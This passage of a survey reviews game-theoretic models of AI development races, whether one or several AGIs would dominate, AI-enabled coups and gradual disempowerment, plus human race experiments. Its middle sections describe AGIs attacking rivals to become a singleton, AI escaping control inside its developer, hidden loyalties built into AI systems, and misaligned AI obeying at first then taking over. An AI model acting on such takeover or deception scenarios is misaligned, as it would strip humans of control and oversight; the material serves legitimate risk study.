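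Things get worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Suppose a player gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. Going first now seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, that is worth 10 to the player, which already covers the cost of deploying, so it would rather deploy an AGI with no commercial value than let the rival go first. At *D* = 1,000, the supposed benefit is 100. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". The players who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust their own methods more than their rival's.

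### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their development speed in response to each other. They published the model shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace the frontier. They examine when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. Pacing means keeping the leading system exactly at the safe limit, which rises as safety research advances, and racing means developing at full speed. A system beyond the limit creates a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

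Here is an example with two firms that start level at the safe limit. A year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by 12% and lowers its rival's by 4%, so both grow by 8% a year if they race. Any system beyond the limit carries a 5% annual risk of disaster, and the firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The values below are multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

| Speed of safety research, as a share of full development speed | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
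|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 50% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 75% | 25.0 | 14.3 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The firms and the danger are the same in each row. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms can stay safe and still grow almost as quickly as they could by racing.

Two thresholds for the annual risk separate the rows. The lower one is the growth in joint profits that the firms give up by pacing together, and they race if the risk is below it. When safety research moves at half of full speed, this threshold is half of 8%, or 4%. The upper threshold is the growth a firm gives up by pacing alone, here half of 12%, or 6%. Between the two, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the coordination game.

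Above the upper threshold, constant racing breaks down because a leader has a reason to slow down even if its rival never will. By staying at the safe limit, the leader keeps both firms safe until its rival catches up. A country in the RAND game cannot do this because the shared loss applies as soon as either side accelerates, and a player in Tan's model cannot do it because its rival is always ready to deploy.

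Low risk forces firms to race because each can secure at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does, so no agreement can hold it to a pace that would give it less. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough and start level at the safe limit, every equilibrium is a permanent race, even when they can make promises and threats based on past conduct.

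"Low" here means low compared with the growth in profits. In the first row of the table, both firms accept a 5% annual risk, which adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over twenty years. They do so because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to the rest of society.

The example also assumes that the danger jumps to 5% as soon as a system passes the limit. If the danger instead starts at zero and grows with the distance beyond the limit, fast safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the limit. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium even when safety research is very fast, although such research still favours pacing overall.

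In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they see each other's progress immediately. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops pacing, both race forever. A firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival responds, so pacing can last if both firms prefer it to racing and the risk stays below the upper threshold.

A delay in detection brings back some of the temptation to abandon pacing. In a version of the model where a firm can hide a new system until deployment, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With safety research at 50% of full speed, the longest tolerable delay is about eleven years at a 5% annual risk, but less than two years at 4.2%, where the firms have little reason to prefer pacing. If growth, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, these limits would fall to about thirteen months and two months,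 so faster AI progress would require equally faster detection. This version assumes that a hidden system is harmless until deployment, which is doubtful for an AGI that might escape human control inside the company that built it.

Firms that cooperate can also be unsafe. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safe limit, and both get higher payoffs than they would from pacing.

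In their companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the outcome again depends on what each firm believes about its rival. A firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. If each thinks its rival is sufficiently likely to be rational, there is no equilibrium in which both race forever.

### Laggards who gamble

In most of these models the players start from equal positions, but Stafford and colleagues' model shows why a capable state that is behind may risk a disaster if enmity between the states is high. States gradually learn about a technology and can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or deploy a weaker version that they understand better. Every state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner's payoff is 0 and a loser's is −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states and is always less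 than 1. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

A simplified case shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose its best version has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of achieving nothing, and the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits or achieves nothing. If *e* is 0.3, gambling has an expected loss of 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.32, while waiting has a loss of 0.3, so the laggard waits. If *e* is 0.6, the losses are 0.53 for gambling and 0.6 for waiting, so the laggard gambles, even though a disaster would be worse for it than defeat.

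A laggard that catches up may become more careful. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state that deploys the most advanced version of its technology runs an 11% risk of disaster, but once it has learned more, it can get the same capability with a 1% risk. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one if hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win. Otherwise, the laggard does not take large risks while it is behind, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

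For comparison, Stafford and colleagues also considered disasters that harm only the state that causes them. Laggards still gamble in that version, but shared risk gives the leader another reason to hurry, because winning quickly can end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This resembles the Saviour's Trap, except that the leader may be right to think its rival is more dangerous.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In an example with fairly low hostility, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. Reducing the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions do lower the total risk, because both states are already using that version. Safety research is more likely to help when hostility is high, because the states are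 then more likely to take the risk anyway.

This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety research favours pacing, because the two models describe different kinds of research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research raises the level of capability that firms can reach without danger. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research makes the reckless option less dangerous and so more tempting. The same effect appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a lower risk beyond the safe limit encourages firms to race. Research that makes a careful system more useful may therefore do more to slow a race than research that makes a careless one slightly less likely to fail.

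### If there are more than two players

The RAND game, the suicide region model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* all have exactly two players, so they fit a contest between the United States and China better than one among half a dozen companies. Abraham and colleagues leave games with more players to future work. Tan expects his result to hold for any number of players, because the loss from a catastrophe would still appear in every player's payoff and cancel out between any two players. He has not worked out that case formally.

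In a game like RAND's, more players would make restraint harder, as in any coordination game where one hurrying rival is enough to spoil the outcome. A larger shared loss could offset this. Suppose that accelerating brings a gain of 2 and that each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. A country then does best to hold back if it has at most three rivals when the shared loss is 3, or at most fifteen when the loss is 10. These numbers are only a rough guide, but the effect of another competitor seems to depend on how bad everyone thinks a catastrophe would be.

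Stafford and colleagues extended their model to three states, and their main results still held. When hostility was moderate and laggards were moderately capable, two leaders and one laggard could be safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie. They still suspect that additional competitors usually raise the risk. Two evenly matched states may both wait, since each has a good chance of being the first to master a safe version. With more competitors, each has a smaller chance of being first and so less reason to wait.

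## Whether one dominant AGI or several is likelier, and which is safer

Race models usually end when one developer wins. Whether the outcome is then unipolar or multipolar depends on whether the winner can stop everyone else from building AGI. If its rivals survive and catch up, second place is worth much more than most race models assume.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this question in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft apparently never published in a journal. They use "AGI" to mean a system that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself, so their model is about AGIs that act on their own rather than developers that still control their systems.

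An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence. A completed defence protects an AGI against all later attacks. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time is how long it then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs to prepare a defence.
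- The lag is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.

The first AGI can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. The model gives both AGIs the same takeoff time, so takeoff time cancels out, and one power results when

attack time < lag + defence time.

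Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two numerical cases. In the table, the times are in days and the first AGI finishes its takeoff on day 0:

| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Attack ready | Defence ready | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | About 0.3% |

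The probabilities are so extreme because the model assumes little uncertainty. Each duration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only one to three days. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second case were 15 days instead of three, the chance of one power would be about 29%. Nobody can predict these durations to within two weeks, so the cases show how the model works and are not forecasts.

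Someone who cannot estimate the times may still be able to rank them. A single dominant power is certain if either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, and they assign a 92% probability to rankings that meet this condition. In the other 8%, the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence but could still take less time than the two combined, so 92% is the minimum probability of a single dominant power.

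The claim that takeoff time makes no difference conflicts with an argument of Bostrom's. If an AGI needs nine months to start driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence, a project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence three months before its rival's AGI began driving most of its own improvement. Bostrom infers that the leader would have a decisive advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a completed defence works however capable the attacker is, so greater capability doesn't help the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative capability, which seems more realistic.

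Takeoff time also matters if it differs between the two AGIs. An aligned AGI, one whose goals match what people want, might take longer to develop because of the extra safety work. If the second AGI in the slow-attack case needed 15 more days to take off, its defence would be ready on day 33, three days too late.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that lag and defence time are each likely to exceed attack time, which would make a single dominant power more likely. Part of their evidence comes from cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender can each find one, the defender will probably repair a different flaw from the one the attacker found, so the attack will succeed. If both can find all 100, the defender can repair them all and leave the attacker nothing to exploit. AI that makes flaws easy to find could therefore help attackers at first and defenders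 later, and the result might depend on when the first AGI arrives.

### Whether the first AGI would attack

The basic model assumes that the first AGI attacks and the second defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AGI choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the first AGI values victory at 100, not attacking at 50, and a failed attack at 40. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −200, the chance has to be above five in six.

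They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. The second AGI will almost always prepare a defence, because the effort is small compared with the harm of being destroyed. It could attack instead, but although it started later, it would need to have its attack ready before the leader could build a defence. In the slow-attack case, its attack would be ready on day 45, while the leader could have a defence by day 3.

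An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because it is less confident that an attack would succeed and a rival may attack it first. Hiding each AGI's progress from the others could therefore prevent an attack. Political scientists usually hold that rivals who know each other's strength can settle a dispute without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that AGIs cannot bargain.

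They defend this assumption with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon. Rivals may fight even though a settlement would be better for both, either because each gains by lying about its strength or because neither can trust the other to keep the settlement. If the second AGI handed over resources to avoid an attack, the leader would be stronger and could attack anyway. The argument is much weaker if AGIs can verify one another's intentions or make agreements they cannot break. Several AGIs could then divide up the world without a war, and a strong enough agreement might even turn them into a singleton.

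### More than two AGIs

An attacker has to defeat every rival to become the only power, which is harder when there are more of them. If it has a 90% chance of beating each one and the results are independent, its chance of total victory is 90% against one rival, 59% against five and 35% against ten. The real odds might fall faster, because the attacker has to divide its resources among its targets. An AGI that faces ten possible attackers also has more reason to put its effort into defence.

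More projects also tend to shorten the lag, since someone is likely to be close behind the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still hesitate to recommend more projects, because they would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGIs, and to detect and disable any that somebody did build.

The model leaves out coalitions. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares rival AGIs to players in strategy games such as Civilization. A larger empire in these games grows faster and soon becomes unbeatable, unless the weaker players see the threat and combine against it, as human players often do. Several AGIs together might likewise defeat one that could beat any of them alone. Millidge expects such a balance of power to last unless growth is extremely fast.

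The outcome then depends on how much the leader can grow before others catch up. If it has a six-month lead and its capability doubles every three months, its capability will have quadrupled by the time its nearest rival reaches the leader's starting level. If its capability doubles every week, it will have grown to about 67 million times that level. Millidge doubts that capability could double so quickly, because training a new model takes three to six months and each improvement in performance has needed a much larger increase in resources. The leader would also need time to turn intelligence into power. A cyberattack on rival developers might take little time, but winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

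These are reasons to expect several AGIs, at least for a while, and in 2026 the leading developers appear to be close together. But Millidge notes that an AI might improve its skills or supporting software without training a new model, which would be much faster. A single AGI might also avoid the problems that limit the size of human organisations. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) observes that as an organisation grows, misconduct becomes harder to spot and information takes longer to pass through its levels. Copies of one AGI that shared the same goals could expand much further before they had these problems.

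The possibility of a singleton also gives developers a reason to race even if they cannot win. They might hurry to stay close to the leader, because a small gap leaves the leader less time to take control. This would put the same pressure on safety as trying to become a singleton, even though their aim is to prevent one.

### If one AGI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a multipolar outcome is probably safer. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. The only AGI in a unipolar outcome would therefore have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while about a tenth of the AGIs in a large multipolar population would be aligned. Those aligned AGIs may protect people or include them in a coalition.

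How much this helps depends on how many aligned AGIs people need. If each AGI's alignment is independent of the others', the chances are as follows:

| Number of AGIs | At least one is aligned | At least a fifth are aligned | At least half are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 99% | 2% | Almost 0% |

Several AGIs are much better than one if people need only one strong ally, but a single AGI gives them a far better chance if they need allies with half the total power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity needs a "critical mass" of aligned AGIs, but the thought experiment does not show that a tenth is enough. They add that small states can gain influence by joining coalitions. But people would have to offer their partners something useful, which may be difficult if AGIs can do all human work more cheaply.

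Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that many misaligned AGIs could compete with one another and still leave humanity powerless. He compares this to people and chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, but people still have far more power over chimpanzees than chimpanzees have over people.

The thought experiment also assumes that each AGI's alignment is independent of the others', but developers who train AGIs with similar data and methods may make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all the AGIs are aligned or none is, and every cell of the table becomes 10%. Having more AGIs then no longer helps when people need only one aligned ally. When they need a majority, their chances improve, because AGIs that each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned rarely produce an aligned majority. With ten AGIs and a 50% chance that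 they are all aligned or misaligned together, the chance of at least one aligned AGI is 38%, compared with 65% if their outcomes are independent.

Some correlation seems likely between whether one AGI is friendly and whether others are. If alignment methods tend to work either very well or hardly at all, a population with exactly one friendly AGI in ten would be unusual. It might arise if some developers were much more careful than others, but the careless developers would then be the least likely to adopt safeguards that researchers recommend. Among companies that all ran copies of one model, the correlation would be almost complete.

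Making AGIs more different from one another would reduce the risk that they all fail together. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that one alignment method may then not work for all of them. Greater variety could therefore raise the chance of having at least one ally while lowering the average AGI's chance of being aligned.

A stronger reason to prefer several AGIs may be that people can learn from early failures. Millidge argues that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, without having seen a similar system. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well only after years of trial and error with weaker models. If the first AGI cannot take over, developers can correct their mistakes in the second and third. This requires that nobody's first mistake is fatal, which depends on how hard it is to defend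 against a hostile AGI. A single project could also learn from its own weaker systems, but it would have no second attempt if it misjudged the one that took control.

### War between several AGIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that people could be a "civilian casualty" of a war between AGIs, even if many of the AGIs were aligned. If we take the 38% chance from the example above and assume that one aligned AGI is enough to protect people unless there is a ruinous war, the chance of such a war would have to reach 73% before ten AGIs became as dangerous as one. But in a multipolar world the risk of war recurs every year, and an annual risk of just 2% would add up to 73% in about 66 years. With a singleton, people take one large risk at the start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a singleton could be safer if conflict between AGIs is sufficiently likely or lasting.

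The balance between attack and defence affects this risk as well as the number of powers. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if defence is as easy as attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first. A peaceful majority could also restrain a single hostile AGI, much as police restrain criminals. If attack is much easier, each AGI has to fear a first strike and the world may not stay multipolar for long. If a multipolar world has lasted for decades, defence is therefore probably fairly strong there, and the world's survival is weak evidence of how dangerous its early years were.

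One aggressive AGI may be enough to start a wider war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares this to a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the others feel less safe. If one AGI sees a benefit in taking over, the others may have to arm or fight even though they would prefer peace. Human factions could make this worse by trying to seize an AGI before another faction uses it against them, or by competing for its loyalty.

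It is uncertain whether rivals could settle their disputes by bargaining. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI and humanity would be especially prone to both of Fearon's causes of war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret AI systems, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Two AGIs might understand each other better than people understand them, but they would still have to measure each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster automation of warfare could make crises harder to manage.

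*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that AI systems serving different owners might calculate that cooperation is necessary to protect them. The systems could share their models of the world and negotiate a common goal, as people do through politics and trade. Their owners would gain some of the benefits of a singleton without accepting one party's goals, but weaker parties would probably get a smaller share.

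### What one power could prevent, and what it could make permanent

The best argument for a singleton is that it could end races and enforce agreements. A government can penalise developers for rushing only if they are within its jurisdiction, while a singleton could penalise anyone anywhere. It could also stop AGIs from fighting or building weapons that make attacking too easy.

An international institution with authority only over dangerous technology could do all this, so the arguments for a singleton don't justify letting the winner of a race rule the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one party can win such a race, and nobody can guarantee which. A party that races in order to enforce safety later also increases the danger now.

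A single dominant AGI's mistakes would be much harder to correct, because if its goals were slightly wrong, no rival could stop it or offer people an alternative. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the choice between one and many "a real dilemma", because a single system would have absolute power over humanity, which people would be tempted to abuse. Even a perfectly aligned AGI could produce a tyranny if it were aligned with a tyrant.

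Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers who will obey them, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI could remove this check in three ways:

- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
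- Someone inside a developer could build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A chief executive might instruct the company's AI workforce to give the next generation such a loyalty, and each generation could pass it on until loyal systems reached the armed forces.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

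The number of developers matters most for whether one leader has exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI comes to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, the largest company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of its AI by 2030. A leader who alone controlled these copies would have more expert advice than any government has today. If other developers had comparable systems, their AI could help governments detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, repair security flaws and resist a coup.

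Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI. They advise governments to avoid centralising development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. They also recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures could preserve several centres of power within a country even if it had only one AGI project.

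A coup would still be a danger with several AGI developers. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when their leaders could stop other forces from intervening. Each additional company has executives who might attempt one, so more companies could mean more attempts, even if each had less chance of success. A rival company's AGI offers no protection if a head of state controls both companies. Protection depends on whether the people who could resist have their own AI and are free to use it.

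The effects of a coup could last much longer than those of past coups. A ruler who no longer needed human supporters could replace even close allies with AI systems, and those systems could preserve the ruler's goals indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues note that other states might prevent the regime from lasting indefinitely if the ruler controlled only one country. But if that country were far ahead in AI, its ruler might effectively gain control of the rest of the world.

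A human coup could also help a misaligned AI. In an online discussion of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it. The AI could then keep the power for itself. If it handed power over, this would be some evidence that alignment had worked, although Davidson and colleagues warn that misaligned AI might obey at first and take over later. Measures against coups may therefore also reduce the risk of AI takeover, especially if they keep people in positions where they can refuse an order.

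### How aligned systems could still serve people badly

A multipolar world could go wrong even if every AGI were aligned with its owner and none started a war. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that has much the same result whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's examples include wars and economies. In an economy, for example, if one company refuses to do something profitable but harmful, another may do it instead.

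Thomas Krendl Gilbert argues that the structure of a market can matter more than what any one firm does. Someone trying to explain a bad market outcome would ask whether the market had monopolies, effective regulation or trade unions. If so, making one firm's AGI better aligned might change little.

In one of Critch's stories, companies automate their management and production and increasingly trade with one another. This "production web" eventually needs nothing from companies outside it, and people can no longer redirect it. It keeps expanding until it uses up resources people need to survive.

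One objection is that an aligned company could automate just as fully and join the same web. Its AGI could earn profits as efficiently as any other company's and spend them as the shareholders wanted. If all the companies were aligned, it is not clear why any of them would use its resources against its own shareholders' interests.

Several AGIs can leave everyone worse off even if each serves its owners faithfully, because a company can profit from actions that harm everyone else. Suppose that ten companies can each expand, which earns a company's owners 3 but causes pollution that costs the owners of all ten companies 1 each. Each AGI will advise its owners to expand, because they gain 3 and lose only 1 by doing so, whatever the other companies do. If all ten expand, each company's owners earn 3 and lose 10, so they are worse off than if none had expanded, even though every AGI gave its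 owners correct advice. People who own no shares do worse still, since they get the pollution and none of the profits.

AGIs might be good at solving this problem. They could calculate the damage, propose a limit and check that every company kept to it. But they would still need a way to punish a company that broke the agreement, and somebody would have to represent people who owned no AGI. Critch's story is therefore much less convincing if governments can tax pollution and redistribute profits, though competition between states might stop them from doing so.

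Competition could also favour AGIs that care less about people. Suppose that aligned AGIs begin with 90% of all resources and spend part of their income on people, so their resources grow by 9% a year. The other AGIs reinvest everything, so their resources grow by 10%. The aligned AGIs would lose their majority after about 240 years. If growth were ten times as fast, at 90% and 100% a year, they would lose it after about 43 years. Millidge also raises the possibility that AGIs could drift from their original goals as they learn from one another. Aligned AGIs could use their early majority to restrain the others, but only if they acted together before losing it.

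*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over society even if no AGI seizes power or disobeys an order. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would lose less if its citizens went on strike. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in another, since companies with more economic power can also influence laws and public opinion.

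The reply to Critch is partly convincing here too. People with aligned AGIs could ask them to predict where these changes would lead, and voters could demand a share of the income from AI before their work lost its value. People would also start with legal ownership and political rights, which chimpanzees never had. But a warning is of limited use to a company that would lose its market by acting on it alone, or to a state that fears falling behind its rivals. People would have a better chance of securing their position while companies and governments still depended on them.

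## Experiments and exercises with people

Race models assume that competitors calculate their best choice or copy whoever earns the most. Researchers can test this assumption in experiments where people compete for real money. In tabletop exercises, officials and experts play governments or developers in an imagined race to AGI.

### A race between two people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Only 340 of them finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

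Each person played a company in a race against one anonymous rival. In every round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each. Players also earned a few points in each round:

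| Points per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe player earns** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe player earns** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development put the winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that was unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. The loser had no risk. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs and changed nothing else.

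The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but after the first round the average player was unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk to predict unsafe choices. To measure it, they had each player choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how people behaved in the race.

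Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Players in this group were unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is just significant in a simple comparison, but the groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is not significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

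### Following a rival and falling behind

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings are more tentative.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round (a coefficient of 0.832, p < 0.001). For example, a player with a 50% chance of making an unsafe move after a safe one by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

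The effect is weaker in the type of model that Domingos and Han originally planned to use, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. For a player who had just made a safe move and was level with their rival, the coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057), compared with 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the most detailed version of the other model. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs. If both members of a pair are reckless, most unsafe moves will follow another unsafe move even if neither player is reacting to the other. Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients show associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

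The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). But after an unsafe move of their own, players were slightly more likely to be unsafe again if they were further ahead. Race position has no significant effect when the analysis does not separate these situations. The −0.296 coefficient is also not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move.

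One reason to control for the first move is that people who are often unsafe also tend to get ahead, which could hide an effect of falling behind. People who were unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to be unsafe later (coefficient 0.291, p < 0.05), but this association became only marginally significant once the analysis included recent moves and race position.

If people copy a rival's carelessness, one careless company could make the others less careful even if the others don't like taking risks. The same copying could spread safe conduct if each company can see what the others are doing. Players in this experiment saw both sides' moves, earnings, risk and progress after every round, which is far more than AI developers know about one another.

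### What the payoffs favour

The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% is easier to understand from the payoffs. Suppose that each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and that the race lasts nine rounds, the average under the rules. If *r* is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

- Two safe players tie, so each gets 50 points for the race and 9 for the rounds, or 59 in total.
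- A safe player with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets 0.6 points a round, or 5.4.
- An unsafe player with a safe rival wins 100 points and gets 2.4 a round, or 121.6 in total. It keeps this with probability 1 − *r*.
- Two unsafe players each get 50 points for the tie and 18 for the rounds, or 68, and keep this with probability 1 − *r*.

If the rival is safe, being unsafe is the better choice when 121.6(1 − *r*) is greater than 59, which means *r* is below 51.5%. If the rival is unsafe, being unsafe is the better choice when 68(1 − *r*) is greater than 5.4, which means *r* is below 92.1%. When *r* is between these two limits, the result is the coordination game described earlier, with one safe and one unsafe equilibrium.

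| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe | How often people were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

The two groups that Domingos and Han first planned to compare were thus both playing a coordination game. At 90%, two safe players earn almost nine times as much as two unsafe ones. But a player who expects an unsafe rival still earns slightly more by being unsafe (6.8 points instead of 5.4), so distrust could have kept people unsafe at both levels. At 10%, being unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, but people still chose safety more than a third of the time.

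This explanation is incomplete because real players can switch between safe and unsafe moves during a race. Even at 90%, a player that is unsafe once in nine rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move finishes half a step behind and gets 16.6 points without any risk, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe throughout.

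Domingos and Han added two copying strategies to their calculation, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. With these included, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10% and 60% risk, every equilibrium began with unsafe moves, while at 90% the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and copy. The fuller calculation predicts a large difference between 60% and 90% risk, but the players' choices did not differ that much.

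Small stakes may be one reason. In a race of average length, a winner who suffered a setback lost less than £2.50 and kept the fixed £2 payment for taking part. People might accept a high risk of losing so little but be much more careful with a company or a country.

The experiment also covers only private risk. A rival's recklessness could make a player lose the race but could not otherwise harm it. Players therefore had no reason to slow down to keep both companies safe, as the leader sometimes does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or to hurry because they trusted a rival's methods less than their own. They also could not talk to each other or make promises. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment does not show how a third would change their behaviour.

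### Two sellers and four sellers

Economists have much more evidence from market experiments about how the number of competitors affects coordination. In a Cournot market, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The sellers earn the most together if they all limit their output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Developers that agree to slow down for safety face a similar temptation, but their restraint is supposed to benefit the public, whereas sellers who limit output harm customers.

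To see how numbers matter, suppose that the price is 120 minus total output, and that production costs nothing. Joint profits are highest when the sellers produce 60 units between them. The table shows one seller's profit per round:

| Sellers | All limit output | It alone breaks the agreement | All compete | Chance of another round needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 53% |
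| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 57% |
| 4 | 900 | 1,406 | 576 | 61% |
| 5 | 720 | 1,296 | 400 | 64% |

The last column assumes that everyone competes forever after the first breach. Breaking the agreement raises a seller's profit for one round by about 13% with two sellers and by 56% with four. But sellers also lose more profit from a return to competition when there are more of them, so the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain the agreement rises only gradually. On these payoffs alone, we might expect cooperation to become a little harder with each extra seller.

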